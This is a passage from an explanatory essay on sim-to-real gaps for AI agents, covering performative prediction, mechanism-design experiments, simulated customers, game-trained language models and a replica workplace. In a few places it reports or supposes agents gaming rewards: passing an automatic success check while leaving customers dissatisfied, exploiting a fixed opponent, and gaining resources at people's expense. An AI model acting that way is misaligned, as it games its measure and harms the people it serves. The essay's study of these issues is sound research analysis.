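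The law also forbids some coalitions that a game would reward. Two shops that agree to raise their prices together are forming an illegal cartel in many countries, even though a similar alliance would be sensible in Diplomacy. Training only on the score gives an agent no reason to distinguish legal agreements from illegal ones. Its developers could add a penalty for illegal agreements, but they would need a simulator that can detect them.

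The hardest thing to add may be the people a negotiator represents. Armies in Diplomacy go wherever the player sends them, but a union leader has to win the members' vote on a pay deal, and a party leader who joins a government can lose the party's support. Such negotiators also have to bargain with their own side, which sometimes helps them, because "my members will never accept that" can be a strong argument. In these experiments, neither the agents nor their human opponents had members who could reject their deals.

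## Learning from simulated people and simulated institutions

A union negotiator has to win over the members, follow the union's rulebook and know which of its rules nobody enforces. An AI agent could practise for such a job only in a simulator that reproduces all of this. Such a simulator is much harder to build than one for a robot hand, mainly because people change their behaviour in response to the agent.

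### People, rules and reactions

A simulator for an agent that approves a company's purchases needs a model of how staff behave, such as how often they request things and what they do after a refusal. It also needs the formal rules, such as a requirement for a second signature on any order above £5,000, and the unwritten ones. For example, staff may routinely split a £9,000 order in two, and the finance department may object only when money is short. The simulator must also include reactions to the agent. If the agent approves every request marked "urgent", staff will soon mark all their requests that way.

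The engineers who trained the robot hand could list the quantities they were unsure of, such as friction and mass, and set a range for each. The list stayed valid whatever policy they trained, because a block doesn't become more slippery when a hand learns to grip it. In the earlier notation, they drew the settings ξ from a fixed distribution p. With people, the distribution depends on the policy, so the objective becomes

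maximise over π:  E_{ξ∼p(π)} [ V(π, ξ) ]

where ξ now includes people's habits. Records from before the agent arrived show how staff behaved towards whoever approved purchases then. They don't show p(π) for a new policy.

### The Lucas critique and a bridge toll

The economist Robert Lucas made this point about economic forecasting in 1976. Economists were using statistical relationships in past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas argued that these relationships partly reflect how people chose to act under the old policies, so they may not hold under new ones. The usual example is the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. If a government tries to exploit this by keeping inflation high, workers and employers come to expect it and set wages to match, and the benefit to employment fades.

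Suppose a city charges £2 to cross a bridge, may charge up to £10, and wants as much revenue as possible. In the past, 1,000 cars crossed each day, so a simulator fitted to the records predicts 1,000 crossings a day at any toll. In fact, every extra pound deters 100 drivers.

| Toll | Cars in simulator | Predicted revenue | Cars in reality | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2 | 1,000 | £2,000 | 1,000 | £2,000 |
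| £6 | 1,000 | £6,000 | 600 | £3,600 |
| £10 | 1,000 | £10,000 | 200 | £2,000 |

The best policy against past behaviour is a £10 toll, which earns no more than the old toll. The best toll in reality is £6, so the sim-to-real gap is £1,600 a day.

Retraining the simulator on new records makes its revenue forecast accurate but doesn't improve the policy. The new records show 200 cars a day, so the retrained simulator predicts 200 crossings a day at any toll. It therefore recommends £10 again and correctly predicts that the city will collect £2,000 a day.

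Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the study of such situations the name performative prediction in 2020. In their terms, the £10 toll is performatively stable, because it is the best reply to the behaviour that it causes. Formally, a policy π* is stable if it maximises

E_{ξ∼p(π*)} [ V(π, ξ) ]

over π, with people's behaviour held at p(π*). The £6 toll maximises the earlier objective, in which behaviour changes along with the policy. Under certain mathematical conditions, Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable policy, and that this policy is close to the best one if people respond only weakly. The drivers respond too strongly for that.

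The city could instead try several tolls and count the cars at each. Or it could model what drivers want, such as a quick journey at a low price, and work out how they would respond to any toll. Lucas's argument supports the second approach, since a new policy probably changes people's goals less than their habits. Researchers who have tested simulator-trained policies on real people have used versions of both.

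### Tax schedules from simulated workers

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) gave simulated workers goals instead of recorded habits. Four workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. The most skilled earns 22.2 coins per house and the least skilled 11.3. Each uses reinforcement learning to maximise a utility that rises with coins, at a diminishing rate, and falls with labour. A planner also learns to set the tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares.

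The planner's score is equality multiplied by total income, where equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same. For two workers with 30 and 10 coins, equality is 0.5 and the score is 0.5 × 40 = 20. If a tax leaves them with 16 coins each, total income falls to 32, but equality rises to 1, so the score rises to 32.

Because the workers keep learning, they respond to taxes. Some learned to reduce their bills by shifting income between tax periods, and the planner had to find rates that worked despite this. In simulation, its schedule scored 16% higher than one based on the economist Emmanuel Saez's leading formula. A later paper, also called *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), reports that in very simple economies the method finds the tax that economic theory recommends, which is a useful check on the method.

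Zheng and colleagues then tested a learned schedule, without adjusting it, on people who played for money through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. Although it had been trained only on simulated workers, the schedule worked reasonably well with people. It balanced equality and productivity about as well as the Saez schedule, and did better on a different measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes. But its 16% advantage from simulation did not clearly carry over, possibly because the simulated workers' goals differed from those of real players.

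### A redistribution rule chosen by vote

Google DeepMind has run three series of experiments with simulated people modelled on human play. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) reports the first. In its game, four players receive coins in each of ten rounds and choose how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players. If the shares are equal, each coin contributed returns 0.4 coins to every player. Contributing a coin therefore leaves the group as a whole 0.6 coins better off but the contributor 0.6 coins worse off, so a selfish player contributes nothing.

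The researchers trained neural networks on about 4,000 records of play to imitate how people contributed and voted. An agent then learned the rule that won the most votes from these virtual players. New groups of people played under this rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a final paid game. The main experiments involved 4,776 people from the UK and the US.

| Rival rule | Vote for the learned rule |
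|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| Players get back their own contribution plus growth | 60.8% |
| Payment by the share of one's own coins contributed | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| Decisions by trained human referees | 63.3% |

The learned rule also rewarded players for the share of their coins they contributed, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. In the most unequal groups, where one player received 10 coins a round and the others 2 or 4 each, it won 47.4% of the vote against the third rival, too close to 50% to show which rule voters preferred.

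The comparison with the fourth rival tests the two ways of modelling people. Koster and colleagues trained this rival in the same way, except that its simulated players tried to maximise their own earnings instead of imitating humans. In unequal groups, it paid mainly the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes. When real people played, the rich players soon stopped contributing, which left the poorer players worse off too. When everyone started with the same number of coins, the two learned rules were about equally popular. So modelling goals instead of habits helps only if the simulated players' goals and learning are close enough to those of real people.

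### Managing a common pool

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a pool of 200 units to manage for four players. In each round, the agent hands out units, and the players decide how many to return. Returned units grow by 40%, so the players must return about 71% of what they receive to keep the pool level. The pool can't exceed 200 units or recover from zero.

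The virtual players learned from human games played under a range of rules, from equal shares to shares proportional to what each player had last returned. The team then tested the trained manager in an experiment with 640 new participants in 160 groups. Forty groups had the trained manager, and each of the others had one of three fixed rules.

Equal shares usually led to a collapse. Proportional shares kept more pools from collapsing but shut some players out permanently, because a player who returned nothing then received nothing to return. The learned manager cut such players off for only about one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer to bring them back. Its groups earned about 150% more than groups under proportional shares, the best fixed rule, and their earnings were more evenly divided.

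The virtual players predicted these results closely. They also predicted how people would respond to a new rule that the researchers designed after studying the manager, even though their training included no human games under that rule. The new rule divides part of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to past returns. With R units in the pool, the fraction divided equally is (R/200)²², which is 32% at 190 units and 0.2% at 150.

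This is the best evidence among these experiments that simulated people can predict reactions to a new policy. But the new rule only changed the mix of two principles that people had already played under. The virtual players might have been much less accurate for a different kind of rule, such as one that rewarded players for reporting each other.

In another experiment, 80 groups each played three games in a row under either a retrained manager or proportional shares. From the first game to the third, earnings rose under the manager and fell under proportional shares, so players did not learn to exploit the manager in that time. They knew the manager's goal but not how it made decisions. An employee who deals with the same system for years would have a much better chance of finding its weaknesses.

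The retrained manager also earned more for its groups than the simple rule did, but players preferred the simple rule, which they considered fairer and easier to understand. The manager was trained to increase earnings, and its training did not take this preference into account.

### Advising people on whom to cooperate with

*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that advised 16 people in a network as they played a 15-round game. Cooperating cost a player 0.05 units per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.10. After each round, the agent could only recommend links to make or break, and players were free to refuse.

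The simulated people were simple. After the first round, the probability that one of them cooperated was

P = 1 / (1 + exp[−(β₀ + β₁s + β₂n + β₃r + θ)])

where s is the number of neighbours, n is how many of them are cooperating, r is that number as a share of s, and θ is the simulated person's own disposition. The researchers fitted the parameters to people who had played without the trained agent. They then trained agents for up to 50 million simulated rounds.

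About 70% of people cooperated at the start. By the last round, the rate was 77.7% in the 13 groups with the trained agent and 42.8% in the 11 groups whose links never changed. A fixed rule that mainly grouped cooperators together reached 61.2%. The agent instead tended to surround uncooperative players with a few cooperators. A simple rule based on this approach worked about as well with new groups.

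Uncooperative players earned at least as much on average as cooperative ones throughout, so money alone can't explain why cooperation rose. Simulated players who cared only about their own earnings would probably have been poor practice for the agent. Like the vote on redistribution rules, this supports the case for simulated players that imitate people.

### How narrow the laboratory institutions were

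The DeepMind experiments show that policies can carry over from simulated people to real ones with no further training. But the institutions were tiny:

| Agent's role | Group size | Length | Participants' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing a shared fund | 4 | 10 rounds per rule | How much to contribute, then a vote |
| Managing a common pool | 4 | 40 rounds in the first test | How much to return |
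| Advising on links | 16 | 15 rounds | Whether to cooperate, and which advice to accept |

The participants had no lawyers, no colleagues outside the game and no way to add a move the designers had left out. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) describes it as an open question whether an adaptive manager can sustain cooperation when people exchange resources locally, in overlapping groups with different structures. People in most real institutions exchange resources this way.

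The agents also started with their powers and used them largely for the participants' benefit, so people had little reason to resist. The richest players were perhaps an exception, and they resisted when a rule neglected them. An agent that tried to gain resources at people's expense would face much more opposition, and these experiments provide hardly any evidence about how well it would do.

### Language models as stand-in customers

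Recording thousands of games for every new institution is expensive, so developers now often use language models as simulated users. One widely used test, τ-bench, has an agent handle requests to an airline or an online shop while a language model plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people, gave each person the same instructions the model would have received, and compared the results with those of 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks.

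The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. The simulators were more polite than people and gave more information at the start. A simulated customer might begin with a full name, email address and order number, whereas a person might just ask for help with a return. As a simulator, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and wrote short messages 1.0% of the time, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% for people.

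An invented example shows why this matters. Agent A is better when customers supply every detail, and agent B is better at asking for what is missing. Suppose 80% of simulated customers supply everything but only 40% of real ones do:

| Agent | All details supplied | Details missing | Score with simulator | Score with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% | 84% | 62% |
| B | 85% | 65% | 81% | 73% |

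The simulator overstates both agents' success and ranks the worse one higher. Training in it would have the same bias, because an agent that rarely needs to ask good questions gets little reward for asking them.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated customers could either underestimate or overestimate how often an agent succeeds with real people. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria tried 18 of the shopping tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. There were three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often GPT-4o had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. On the hardest tasks, where it had never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of US participants. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

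Some of this pattern may come from how the researchers sorted the tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 31% on a task would fail it five times in a row about 16% of the time, so a few of the "impossible" tasks may have been labeled that way by chance. Chance would also make some easier tasks look easier than they were. The two studies also used different agents and mixes of tasks, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

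Simulated and real success rates mostly agree on average. The selection of tasks set the simulated rate at 50% overall, and the rate with US participants was 45.2%. However, the US rate was 50.6% for White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Success rates in the other three countries did not differ significantly from each other or from those of young US participants. A simulator can therefore be about right on average for some groups of people but much too easy for others.

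Better language models may not fix this by themselves. In Zhou and colleagues' study, more capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically, except among OpenAI's GPT models. In a small trial, instructions based on the study's findings made a simulator more human in some ways but less realistic overall. The models in both studies are older than today's best, so the exact percentages are probably out of date.

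Real customers also judged success differently from the benchmark. Among conversations that τ-bench's automatic database check marked as failures, participants considered 70.6% successful. They considered 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. An agent trained on that check could learn to pass it while leaving the customer dissatisfied.

### Four sources of failure in one office task

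Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, proposed in June that developers sort such problems into four kinds, as roboticists do. The simulator may get wrong what the agent observes, which actions it can take, what happens after an action (the transition), or how much the result is worth (the reward). For an agent that pays a company's invoices, the four might look like this:

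| Part | In the simulator | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typed invoices in English | A crooked scan in Polish |
| Action | One payment tool | Two tools with nearly the same name, one of them obsolete |
| Transition | Every payment goes through at once | The bank's system times out, and a second attempt pays twice |
| Reward | 1 point for paying the right amount | Late fees, staff time and the supplier's goodwill also count |

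Developers can test each part separately. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's error rate when using software tools rose from 13.5% with English instructions to 28.5% with Chinese ones. The models often understood the request but filled in Chinese values where the software expected English. This is an observation problem that practice with more languages might fix.

Their measure of the gap is one policy's score in simulation minus its score in reality. For agent A above, this is 84 − 62 = 22 points, which is how much the simulator overestimates A's real score. The sim-to-real gap as defined earlier compares A with the best available policy in reality. If B is the only alternative, that gap is 73 − 62 = 11 points, which is how much lower the real score is if we choose A instead of B.

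The four-part account has no obvious place for people's reactions to the agent. Suppose suppliers notice that the agent never questions invoices under £500, and start splitting their bills. Paying a £490 invoice now has worse long-term consequences than before. Adding random time-outs and typing errors to a simulator would not reproduce this behaviour. The simulator could treat it as part of the transition, but only if it tracked what each supplier had learned about the agent.

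### Would enough variety be enough?

Liu and colleagues recommend domain randomization for language-model agents, which suggests a general way to address the problems above. If nobody can build one accurate simulated person, developers could train an agent with thousands of different simulated people and hope that real people resemble some of them.

The common-pool experiments support this reply to some extent. Virtual players built from data collected under varied rules predicted how people would respond to a new mixture of those rules, and a policy trained on these virtual players worked with new people. Where there are few possible moves, the rules stay fixed and human data are plentiful, varied training can probably provide much of the benefit it gave the robot hand.

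Many simulators can share the same error. Most of the general-purpose simulators in Zhou and colleagues' study were too cooperative, so adding more of them would not have produced an impatient customer who leaves out the order number. Four specialised simulators gave the agent lower success rates than people did, so the range of scores included the human one. But Zhou and colleagues attribute those lower rates to the simulators' poor grasp of their instructions, not to greater realism, so the range doesn't show that any of the simulators behaved like people.

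The number of possible simulated people also grows much faster than any list of physical settings. Suppose a simulated person either cooperates or refuses, depending only on what both sides did in the previous round. That round has four possible outcomes, so the person could follow any of 2⁴ = 16 rules. With two rounds of memory there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules, and with three there are 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. The guarantee for domain randomization weakens as the number of candidate simulators grows. Human data can rule out most of these candidates, as the formula in the network experiment did, but only for situations similar to those in the data.

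A stronger version of the reply would vary how simulated people learn and what they want, instead of giving each one fixed habits. These simulated people could respond to the agent, as the tax-avoiding workers did, and the agent might learn to anticipate their reactions. This approach seems the most promising. A good test would be to let real people spend months looking for ways around the trained policy, with money at stake.

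Even these simulated people could respond only with moves their designers had given them. The workers in *The AI Economist* could change when they earned their income, but they could not emigrate, go on strike or elect a government that would replace the planner. Designers can add any response they think of, but some of the most important responses in the first years of a new policy may be ones nobody has thought of yet.

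## Language models trained on games

Unlike the simulated workers in *The AI Economist*, a language model has learned about the world from text, including strikes, emigration and elections, and it can bring these up without a designer's help. It also acts by writing text, which can express a wage offer as well as a chess move. For skills to transfer, game training therefore only has to change how the model reasons and acts, for example by making it consider an opponent's reply before choosing a move.

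A language model already has many abilities before it trains on a game, and this advantage makes transfer harder to measure. If AlphaZero's chess network had played decent shogi, the skill could only have come from chess. If a language model gets better at mathematics after practising poker, it may have learned something from poker, or it may just be making better use of ability it already had.

### One round of self-play

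Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game in which players trade resources such as wood and gold. Kuhn poker has only three cards. Each player puts in a chip, receives one card and can bet one more chip. The training loop works as follows:

1. Pick one of the games at random. A single model plays both sides, and a prompt tells it which role it has on each turn.
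2. On each turn, the model reads a description of the game in text, writes out its reasoning and ends with a move. A program extracts the move and updates the game.
3. At the end, give the winner +1 and the loser −1, or both 0 for a draw. Nothing earns a reward before then.
4. Subtract the average result for that role in that game.
5. If the difference is positive, make everything the player wrote more likely. If it is negative, make it less likely. The updated model then plays the next games.

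With R as the result and b as the running average for the role, the fourth step is

b ← 0.95b + 0.05R,  A = R − b

Suppose the player who moves first in tic-tac-toe averages a score of 0.4 and the other player averages −0.4. Subtracting each player's average makes a win count as about 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second, who had the harder job. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

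Transfer depends on the training step, because it reinforces the model's reasoning along with its move. A poker player who holds the lowest card and faces a bet loses one chip by folding and two by calling. If the model works this out by listing both cases and goes on to win, training makes it more likely to list cases in future, and listing cases also helps with solving equations.

### Gains in mathematics from three small games

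Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two covering science and other subjects. They also trained copies of each model to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model. The average scores were:

| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
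| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The large gains are all in base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The last two models had already been trained to follow instructions or to reason, and they gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points.

Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4%, nearly as high as training on all three games together. Kuhn poker has only three cards and involves very few strategic ideas, so the model probably gained a general habit of working through problems in writing.

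Training against an opponent that moved at random made the model's performance collapse. When the model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its benchmark scores improved less than with self-play. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit that particular opponent, much as the Go attackers learned to exploit KataGo. In self-play, the opponent improved too, and the win rate stayed close to 50%.

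### Cooperation, abstract reasoning and foresight

Even SPIRAL's negotiation game ends with a winner and a loser, so it cannot reward both sides for a good deal. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a cooperative game, Hanabi. Qwen3-4B, which already reasons at length, was trained on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a miniature version of Hanabi, then tested on a more complex game of each kind. The model trained on all three games improved by 28.7% on Leduc Hold'em, a larger poker game, and by 22.9% on a harder version of Hanabi. A model trained only on tic-tac-toe also got better at miniature Hanabi, although tic-tac-toe has no partner and no hidden cards.

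The researchers then used the trained model in two existing systems where several copies of a model answer a question together, by debating in one system and cooperating in the other. Scores rose by up to 3.5 points on average, and by up to 10 points on the AIME mathematics competition, which is three more correct answers out of 30. Working alone, the model gained about 2 points on average, which suggests that game training slightly improved teamwork as well as reasoning. But every question had a fixed correct answer, and the copies had no resources or promises to bargain over.

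A win or a loss doesn't reveal whether the reasoning behind it would be useful outside the game. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, therefore had GPT-4 grade the reasoning during training. One grade, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and is high for general methods, such as computing expected values, and low for rules of thumb about kings and queens. The other, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens and adapts during the game. The value of a game for training becomes

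A′ = φA + 0.2ψ

where A is the result minus the role's average, as before. A win worth 0.6 keeps its full value if φ is 1 and loses it if φ is 0. The formula has an odd side effect, since it also cancels the penalty for losing with game-specific reasoning, while abstract reasoning that loses gets the full penalty.

This method raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on the eight benchmarks from 33.1% to 43.3%. When Feng and colleagues trained the same model with SPIRAL's published code, its average rose only 4.4 points, to 37.5%. Liu and colleagues had reported a gain of 10.5 points. Some of the difference may be noise in the competition problems, where a single answer can move a score by 3 points. But SPIRAL also did worse on the larger benchmarks, so its results may depend heavily on the details of the setup.

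STRATAGEM's extra gain may have little to do with games. GPT-4's grades contain information about what good reasoning looks like, and grading the model's work on ordinary homework problems might have helped just as much.

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to train strategic skill more directly. In their method, each training update includes a term estimating how a change in the model's play would alter what the other player learns, and how that would affect the model's own results. They trained the models on two word games. In one, a speaker helps a listener identify an object by naming one feature at a time. In the other, an attacker tries to get a defender to say a secret word. The researchers then tested the models on seven other games, including an auction and a game about dividing treasure.

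| Model | Untrained | After imitating recorded games | With standard reinforcement learning added | With foresight training added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 51.5 | 57.2 | 56.7 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57.7 | 61.0 | 62.1 | 64.3 |

The figures for untrained models are averages of their seven game scores. Wang and colleagues report 51.49 for untrained Qwen3-14B, but that doesn't match the model's game scores and would make the total gain look about twice as large.

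Foresight training did better than standard reinforcement learning for both models, which is evidence that anticipating another player can carry over to new games. But the gains were uneven, and Llama's score fell from 28.9 to 13.3 in the auction, the test closest to a market. All seven tests were games, so they do not show whether foresight would help in a real auction.

### The Diplomacy model and customer support

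A more ambitious claim concerns Diplomacy, which requires much more strategy than tic-tac-toe. Duffy (2026) reports in *We Trained an AI on a Board Game* that his company, Good Start Labs, fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, on thousands of rounds of the game. The model improved by over 10% on other games such as Hanabi and Wordle. It also did better on τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-support test τ-bench, and on AssetOpsBench, an IBM test of industrial tasks such as monitoring equipment. The article includes a graph, but its text gives no scores for either test. Duffy's explanation is that Diplomacy and customer support both require keeping track of context while priorities shift.

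Good Start Labs' *Diplomacy RL*, the information page for a published model, describes a training run in which the model played France against six copies of Grok-4-fast. The copies did not learn during the run, so this was not self-play. Training stopped after 3,184 episodes of at most ten phases each, with 25 of the 240 planned updates completed. France starts with three supply centres, and the average number it held rose from 3.93 to 4.87, far from the 18 needed to win.

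The reward rose from 2.20 to 7.01, but it also included a small bonus for each message sent during movement phases and a penalty for badly formed commands. The increase therefore reflects more messages and better-formed commands as well as better play. The company states that the run had no separate held-out evaluation during training and that its figures are training rewards, not benchmark results.

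The article and the model page may well describe the same run. Both involve the same company and base model, the run took place two months before the article appeared, and 3,184 episodes would fit "thousands of rounds". But neither refers to the other, so the benchmark gains could have come from a different run. If they did come from this one, they appeared after about a tenth of the planned training, when the model had gained less than one supply centre on average. The model is unlikely to have learned much about alliances by then.

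Duffy is co-founder and chief executive of Good Start Labs, which trains AI models on games and produces training data for AI companies, according to Every's *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games* (2025). Every, which published Duffy's article, also helped set up the company. Duffy adds that Arcee, an American AI lab, uses the company's Diplomacy environment to train its models. These interests make the missing scores and controls more important, though they don't make the claim false.

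### Formatting, longer reasoning and random rewards

All these gains could have causes other than strategic learning. The simplest is better formatting. A model that knows the right answer gets no credit if it writes the answer somewhere the test doesn't check, and training on games penalizes the same mistake. MARSHAL, for instance, deducts 10 points for an invalid move, while a player can earn at most 4 points from a game.

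SPIRAL's results suggest that much of the improvement in play came from learning to format moves correctly. Before training, the base model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a program that chose legal moves at random won 24.5%. This suggests that the model often failed to produce a legal move. In Pig Dice, where players decide when to stop rolling, the model's win rate rose from 0.2% to 97.6% after training only on tic-tac-toe, which has no dice. Across six games, the model trained on all three of SPIRAL's training games won 59.5% on average, compared with 57.6% for an instruction-tuned model without the game training.

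Formatting could also help explain the Diplomacy case. The Diplomacy model had to act by writing commands to 12 software tools, and customer-support agents in τ²-bench also use tools. Practice at writing valid commands might raise the model's τ²-bench score even if it learned nothing about negotiation.

Longer reasoning is a weaker explanation for the gains in mathematics. SPIRAL's replies stayed about the same length during training while its benchmark average rose from 40% to 47%, and MARSHAL penalised long replies. Length matters more for tasks with many steps. The Diplomacy model's turns per episode rose from 117 to 221, so it may simply have learned to work for longer.

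One explanation is that almost any training might have helped. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems but rewarded its answers at random. The model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of this research. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME problems.

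Researchers still disagree about the cause:

- **Existing habits.** The training algorithm limits how far one update can change the probability of a word. This limit, called clipping, may favour what the model already tends to write, including a useful habit of reasoning in computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the effect of clipped training mainly to changes in how widely the model spreads its guesses, and not to information in the rewards.
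- **Memorised problems.** Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this problem, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- **An unfair starting score.** *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat format sharply reduced the scores of Qwen base models. Their scores before training probably understated their ability, so some of the later gain was only a recovery.
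- **Unused ability.** *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that random rewards can make a model's existing ability easier to use. The effect depended on whether the prompt contained instructions for solving a mathematics problem, and the same pattern appeared in OLMo-2, Qwen and Llama models.

These findings matter for game training because most of the models above belong to the Qwen family. But SPIRAL also improved Octothinker, a Llama-family model, by 8.0 points, so a peculiarity of Qwen can't fully explain the gains. Liu and colleagues also regard the collapse against random opponents as evidence that random rewards were not enough, but an opponent's random moves don't make the rewards random. The model still wins more often by playing well, and may learn to win with little reasoning.

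A decisive experiment would train four copies of an instruction-tuned model for the same number of updates, with replies of similar length. The copies would differ only in what they practised and what earned a reward. Each possible cause predicts a different pattern of gains:

| What the copy trains on | Strategic learning | General reasoning practice | Better formatting | Any training at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
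| Games, with real results | Gain | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Single-player puzzles, with real results | No gain | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Games, with points only for valid moves | No gain | No gain | Gain | Gain |
| Games, with results shuffled at random | No gain | No gain | No gain | Gain |

Several causes may operate at once, so the sizes of the gains would matter too. The final tests should use problems written after the model's original training ended, to rule out memorised answers. They should also include tasks with opponents or partners, since better algebra alone would be weak evidence of strategic competence.

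### Training in a replica of a workplace

The obvious alternative to a board game for training a better customer-support agent is a simulated support desk. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) describe one that their company, Surge AI, built. Corecraft is a fictional online shop for computer parts. The agent uses 23 software tools to work with the shop's more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products, warranties and so on.

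The records are deliberately untidy. For example, a search returns at most ten orders without warning that there are more, so a careless agent will miss some. In one kind of task, the agent must check whether a computer's parts fit together, recommend replacements and work out the new price.

The researchers trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks. For each task, the model made 16 attempts, each in its own copy of the shop. Another language model checked each final answer against criteria written by experts, and the reward was the share of criteria met. Training reinforced attempts that scored above the average of the 16. If an attempt met six of eight criteria and the average attempt met four, it counted as 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25.

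After one pass through the tasks, the share of 150 new Corecraft tasks on which the model met every criterion rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also improved on tests that Surge AI had not used for training:

| Outside benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Simple | Single calls to a tool | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| BFCL Parallel | Several calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-bench Retail | Support for simulated shoppers | 68.7% | 76.1% |
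| Toolathlon | Long tasks in 32 software applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

Toolathlon is the most informative of these because its tasks include grading coursework and managing servers, which have little to do with computer parts. The model also became more reliable, solving 17.6% of the tasks in all three attempts, up from 9.3%. The number of turns it took per task rose from 27.9 to 33.2, so part of what it learned may have been to keep working longer.

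This evidence is better documented than the Diplomacy case because it includes scores on named tests before and after training. But it doesn't show that realism caused the transfer. Mehta and colleagues left comparisons with simpler versions of Corecraft to future work, and they didn't train the same model on a board game. A fair comparison would train one copy of GLM 4.6 on Corecraft and another on Diplomacy, with equal computing time, and test both on Toolathlon.

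Other companies that sell training tasks report similar results. *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set* (Robinson, 2026) describes a model that Mercor trained on professional tasks. The model improved on three outside benchmarks, gaining 5.7 points on a test of professional reasoning. Surge AI reports gains on three outside benchmarks from training on another set of workplace tasks. The training set has the same name as one of these benchmarks, Toolathlon, but the company says the tasks don't overlap.

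### From benchmarks to people with their own interests

Corecraft teaches an agent to follow a company's rules but hardly tests strategic competence. No rival shop undercuts the company's prices, and each task starts from a fresh copy of the company, so customers can't learn over time that the agent grants refunds too easily. A model could do very well in Corecraft and still be easy to exploit in a real shop.

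The gains in mathematics came on tasks even less like dealing with institutions, since an equation doesn't react to the person solving it. Case-by-case reasoning may well help a negotiator, but only if the negotiator lists the right cases. In an unfamiliar company or country, that requires knowledge of the people involved.

Gains with simulated customers are closer to real-world gains, but how well they transfer is still uncertain. GPT-5.2 scored 14 points higher with the most favourable simulator than with people, a gap about twice as large as the gain that Corecraft training produced on τ²-bench. The Corecraft gain still counts as an improvement because the model faced the same kind of simulated customers before and after training, but some of it may not carry over to real customers.

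A more direct test would have two versions of the same model, one trained on games and one not, negotiate supply contracts with real firms for a year. Researchers could then compare the terms each version obtained and how many suppliers were willing to renew.

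## Running a business in simulation and in the real economy

Language models have run small businesses, both simulated and real. Corecraft, the replica shop in the previous section, was used to train a model, but the simulated businesses here mainly test general-purpose models. The question is therefore whether a good score in a simulated business predicts good results in a real one, not how large the sim-to-real gap is.

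### A simulated year with a vending machine

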